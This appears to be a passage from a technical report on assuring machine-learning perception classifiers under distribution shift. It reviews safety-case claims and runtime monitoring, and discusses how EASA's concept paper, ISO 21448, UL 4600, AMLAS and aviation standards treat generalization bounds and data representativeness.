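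In the running example, a wrapper that divided scenes by snow could report an error of up to 4.5% in snow and 0.6% otherwise, provided that northern snow is no harder than the snow in the test data. If the inputs change, developers would also have to remeasure the share of failures that trigger a warning.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the approach to series of inputs. It evaluates wrappers by the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of error and the outcome, and separately reports the part due to estimates below the observed error rate. That part should matter most to an assessor, since overestimates only make the vehicle more cautious.

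### One claim written out

Recent safety cases treat protection against shift as a separate claim. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a safety case for automated valet parking that requires developers to verify that their data represent the target domain. It calculates confidence values for the argument and links them to evidence about the model and its operation.

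*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which is not about perception, includes the claim that a system's error rate will not drift past a limit ε during deployment, and supports it with continued training during operation. The paper acknowledges that the claim does not hold where even a few errors can cause great harm. Road traffic is such a setting, and a frozen classifier also lacks the claim's support because it receives no further training.

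For the running example, the available evidence could support a claim of 2.0%, not the 1% that the developers want. It might read: "In the northern city in winter, classifier version 4.1 is wrong about at most 2.0% of scenes, with 95% confidence." Each supporting claim needs its own evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Withdraw the main claim if |
|---|---|---|
| In the temperate city, the error is at most 5.04% in snow and 0.63% otherwise | 10,000 labelled scenes, each from a separate trip | some scenes prove to be frames from the same clip |
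| Snow makes up at most 30% of northern scenes | Weather records and a count in 100,000 unlabelled scenes | the vehicles count more than 30% over a month |
| Neither kind of scene is harder in the north | Labelled northern scenes and a comparison of labelling rules | a monthly sample of 100 labelled scenes contains six or more errors |
| Kinds of scene missing from the source make up at most 0.04% | A search of northern images by people who know the city | a new kind of road user becomes common |
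| The vehicle's own driving does not make scenes harder | Supervised drives with the system switched on | the driving software changes |
| The vehicles run the tested classifier with the tested camera | Software and production records | either one changes |

The third supporting claim is the hardest to establish. Confirming both error limits with northern labels alone would take 72 snowy scenes and almost 600 others, with no errors on any of them. That total is more than twice the 299 scenes needed for the stronger claim of a 1% error limit.

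The monthly sample is a weaker check that can continue after release. If the true error were 2.0%, the developers would withdraw the claim by mistake in about 1.5% of months. They would have a 94% chance of noticing an error of 10% within a month, but only a 38% chance of noticing an error of 5%.

A sudden change needs a faster response than a monthly count allows. Vogt and colleagues suggest several thresholds for the network's uncertainty, so that the vehicle first issues a notification, then slows down, then enters a safe state. Developers would have to set these thresholds with labelled data from conditions such as night and snow.

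## What standards and regulators' guidance ask for

An assessor usually judges an assurance case against a published standard or a regulator's guidance. In that case, a generalization bound can be *required evidence*, a result that developers must submit under the guidance. It can also be *supporting rationale*, a reason to believe that other evidence, such as a test, is sufficient.

### Road vehicles

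The developers in the running example would probably begin with ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is inadequate. One such hazard is a camera system missing a pedestrian in low sun. Developers who follow the standard test the vehicle in known hazardous scenarios and gather evidence, for example from long test drives, that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

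UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but lets developers choose much of the evidence. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, puts more weight on data coverage. Developers who use it must argue that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

Borg and colleagues used AMLAS for the SMIRK safety case. They describe both AMLAS and ISO 21448 as high-level guidance that leaves each project to work out details such as SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians. Developers could therefore submit a generalization bound for a new city, but they would have to defend its assumptions themselves.

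### Law, proposals and standards in aviation

Aviation guidance is more specific. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, explicitly asks for generalization bounds in its non-binding guidance.

For high-risk systems, Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and representative data that reflect the geographical setting of use, but does not mention generalization bounds. In aviation, these requirements take effect through the sector's own rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07, a draft notice that creates no obligations. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation was to last three months, and a second notice in 2026 would extend the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA intends to amend several sets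 of rules, including those for aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes.

Industry is writing its own standard because existing aviation software standards assume that written requirements determine what a program does. Data largely determine what a trained model does, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) considers the existing standards insufficient. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need.

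The new standard is numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report from June 2026 still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG 114*, gives June 2027 as the due date for supporting information for users of the standard. ARP stands for "Aerospace Recommended Practice", so companies would be free to use other methods unless a regulator made this one mandatory.

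### EASA's objective on generalization bounds

In March 2024, EASA (2024) published Issue 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper*, which gives guidance on systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It sets objectives for applicants (the companies seeking approval) and describes "anticipated" means of compliance, which are methods EASA expects to accept. Under Objective LM-04, applicants "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds".

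EASA defines the generalization gap *G* as the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. Its example of a bound uses the VC dimension *d*. For *N* training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ:

*G* < √[(*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*]

EASA gives no worked figures for its formula. For a simple model with a VC dimension of 10 and a million training images, the generalization gap is at most 1.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a neural network with a VC dimension of one million and the same number of images, the bound is 83 points. A common textbook version of the bound gives 130 points for that network, so the printed formula seems to leave out some constants. Even with the printed formula, reducing the bound to half a point would take about 560,000 training images per unit of VC dimension, or 560 billion for this network.

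EASA concedes that generalization bounds for large models are often too high unless applicants have an unreasonable amount of training data, but it does not rule out sharper bounds in the near future. Two years later, *Bound to Disagree* (2026) still describes most bounds as vacuous for medium-to-large networks or valid only for a modified version of the model. The paper belongs to a line of research that bounds a network's error using a simpler model that behaves similarly.

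The formula also assumes that the source and operating distributions are the same. Its probability is over training sets drawn from the input space where the model will operate, and the formula has no term for a difference between domains. If the developers in the running example trained on temperate scenes, even a gap of zero would give them no information about how the model performs in the northern city.

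For now, EASA suggests bounds calculated in the testing phase. These do not depend on the complexity of the model, but applicants need a large test set in addition to the training data. For a frozen classifier, the simplest such bound is the binomial limit, so the developers could offer their 0.63% as a generalization bound, though only for the temperate city.

Another objective, LM-14, requires applicants to verify the bound using the test set. If the bound comes from training data, the test is an independent check, but a loose bound passes it easily. A network with no training errors and an error bound of 83% would pass even if it were wrong on 80% of the test images. If the bound comes from the test set, checking it on the same images adds no evidence, and the developers would need a second labelled sample.

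The objective can also restrict what applicants may build. Bounds are harder to provide for unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels. This is one of EASA's reasons for initially limiting models trained this way to components with low assurance levels.

### Data coverage and representativeness

EASA calls complete and representative data a prerequisite for deriving generalization bounds. Several of its objectives therefore concern the data:

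| Objective | What EASA asks for | What the developers in the running example have |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A quantifiable generalization bound | 0.63%, valid for the temperate city |
| LM-09 | Measured test performance, reported to the safety assessment | An error of 0.50% in the temperate city |
| LM-14 | Evidence that the bound is valid | No second labelled sample |
| DM-07 | Verified data, including completeness and representativeness | 2% snow in the test, 30% in operation |
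| DM-08 | Test data that cover the whole ODD | 200 snowy scenes and possibly no kicksleds |
| RU-01 | An impact assessment before reusing a model | No assessment yet |

To be representative, data must be an independent sample from the input space "according to the right distribution". EASA suggests standard statistical tests for simple parameters such as altitude or image brightness. Such a test for snow would reject the developers' data, because snow appears in 2% of their 10,000 scenes, which is 61 standard errors below the 30% expected in the northern city.

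Developers could pass a check on parameters such as snow by discarding most of the scenes without it, but snow in temperate regions might still look different from snow in the north. EASA warns that comparing only such parameters may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background.

For images, it describes a *distribution discriminator*, a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that the data come from the intended distribution. Like the similar domain classifier used to estimate the H-divergence, it works without labels. A domain classifier that is wrong on 5% of scenes in each city can identify a whole dataset very reliably. If all the scenes come from one city and are independent, a majority vote over 11 of them would name the wrong city about six times in a million.

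The discriminator has to return a high probability for data from the intended distribution and a low one for other data. Developers can test the second property only on the kinds of unsuitable data they have thought to collect. EASA uses the result to accept or reject a dataset, not to calculate a term to add to the error rate, so it avoids the vacuous bounds that the distance theorems produce.

EASA suggests assessing completeness by dividing the input space into cells according to the ODD's parameters and counting the examples in each cell. With ten parameters and five ranges for each, there are about 9.8 million cells, and 10,000 scenes would leave at least 99.9% of them empty. A separate verification objective is more practical and requires evaluating performance with coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, with 1,125 combinations of ranges.

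A data coverage argument can show that the developers have not overlooked a combination of conditions, but it does not establish a low error rate for that combination. The 20 labelled scenes with snow and low sun, for example, could not give an upper limit below 14%. The developers need many more scenes to estimate how often the model fails in those conditions.

### Differences between development and operation

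EASA addresses shift under several names. It says applicants should have requirements for monitoring the ODD and detecting inputs from outside the expected distribution, and should look for errors caused by using different cameras in development and operation. It also recommends checking recorded data for *model drift*, which can occur when the operating environment changes over time.

The first two kinds of monitoring could miss the change in how often snow appears in the northern city. An ODD monitor would accept every snowy scene because the ODD includes snow. A detector for unusual images might accept them too, because the labelled data contain 200 snowy scenes. Only a comparison of frequencies would detect the change.

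Objective RU-01 comes closest to the developers' situation. EASA warns that reusing a model in a different ODD can lead to inaccurate results, and asks applicants to assess whether the two ODDs are compatible. An ODD described only by ranges can fit both cities, so the developers would have to include the operating profile to find the difference in this assessment.

EASA developed much of this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight software. EASA describes their first joint report, published in 2020, as an investigation of the challenges of using neural networks in aviation. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) report on a second project in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. The project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft visually. They call a fit between operational inputs and the distribution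 identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for performance guarantees. They state in a disclaimer that the report is not binding advice.

Cima and colleagues also warn that testing several models on one test set can invalidate a guarantee unless developers carefully control this reuse. One way to do so is the earlier correction for choosing among 315 versions of the classifier, which raised the source limit from 0.63% to 0.81%.

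### What EASA's research project found

EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to identify concrete means of compliance for the concept paper. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and Numalis carried it out. Their final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), expresses their own views and does not commit EASA.

The consortium studied three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in images of aircraft, and replacing the lookup tables of a drone collision avoidance system with a neural network. For moderately sized networks, some bounds on the generalization gap were precise enough to add confidence that the behaviour seen in testing would continue, but the bounds computed for deep networks were inconclusive. The consortium also notes that some measures based on parameter size correlate negatively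 with generalization, so a developer who used one to choose between two networks could pick the worse one.

Data representativeness was also difficult to measure. The MLEAP Consortium identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but none of the methods it tested could isolate even a subset of them. The methods helped structure an assessment, but experts had to interpret the results. In slides on the project, EASA also notes a lack of tools designed for these tasks.

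The consortium also questions what a figure such as 95% accuracy means without information about the 5% of cases the system gets wrong, which in an inspection system could include every case of lightning damage.

### Two views of what a bound is for

EASA's objective LM-04 accepts a quantified bound as part of compliance. Companies that build perception systems have argued for a similar position. Daedalean completed a project on runway landing guidance with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described in the technical report *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). Afterwards, Daedalean's head of machine-learning research, Corentin Perret-Gentil, said that the project's development process provides elements for "performance guarantees". Daedalean would benefit commercially if regulators accepted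 such guarantees. Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance* quotes him and adds that the FAA may use the results in developing certification policy.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, also considers a bound on generalization error important, and it calculates one without statistics. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, the company describes dividing the input space into regions and using formal verification to check that a network's error stays below a threshold throughout each region. If the proof succeeds for every region, the bound holds regardless of how often each input occurs, so covariate shift within the verified space cannot invalidate it. But the method is for networks that approximate functions with few, well-defined inputs. It also needs a precise definition of the correct output for every input, and no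 such definition exists for detecting pedestrians in camera images.

Because generalization bounds depend on assumptions about data quality, the MLEAP Consortium considers other quantitative analyses necessary as well as bounds, including statistical hypothesis tests, simulations and conformal prediction.

Parts of EASA's concept paper support using bounds to help set requirements and test results as the evidence for the claim. EASA lists LM-04 among the objectives that can produce new requirements, and under LM-09 the measured test performance goes to the safety assessment. Developers can use a bound to set a requirement by solving it for the sample size. For example, the exact binomial equation shows that a limit of 1% requires 299 error-free scenes, and Pai likewise calculated how many samples the sign detector needs.

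For large perception networks, the two views differ less than they seem to. The bounds that EASA currently considers practical are calculated from the test set, so the developers would submit the same 10,000 scenes and the same limit of 0.63% under either view. The test data must also represent actual operation under both views.

The methods for handling shift could still contribute to the supporting rationale. The developers could cite the weighted limit of 2.0% to explain why they needed more snowy scenes, or use a domain classifier to show which temperate scenes resemble northern ones. They would still have to label scenes recorded in the northern city to meet EASA's objectives on representative data and test coverage there.
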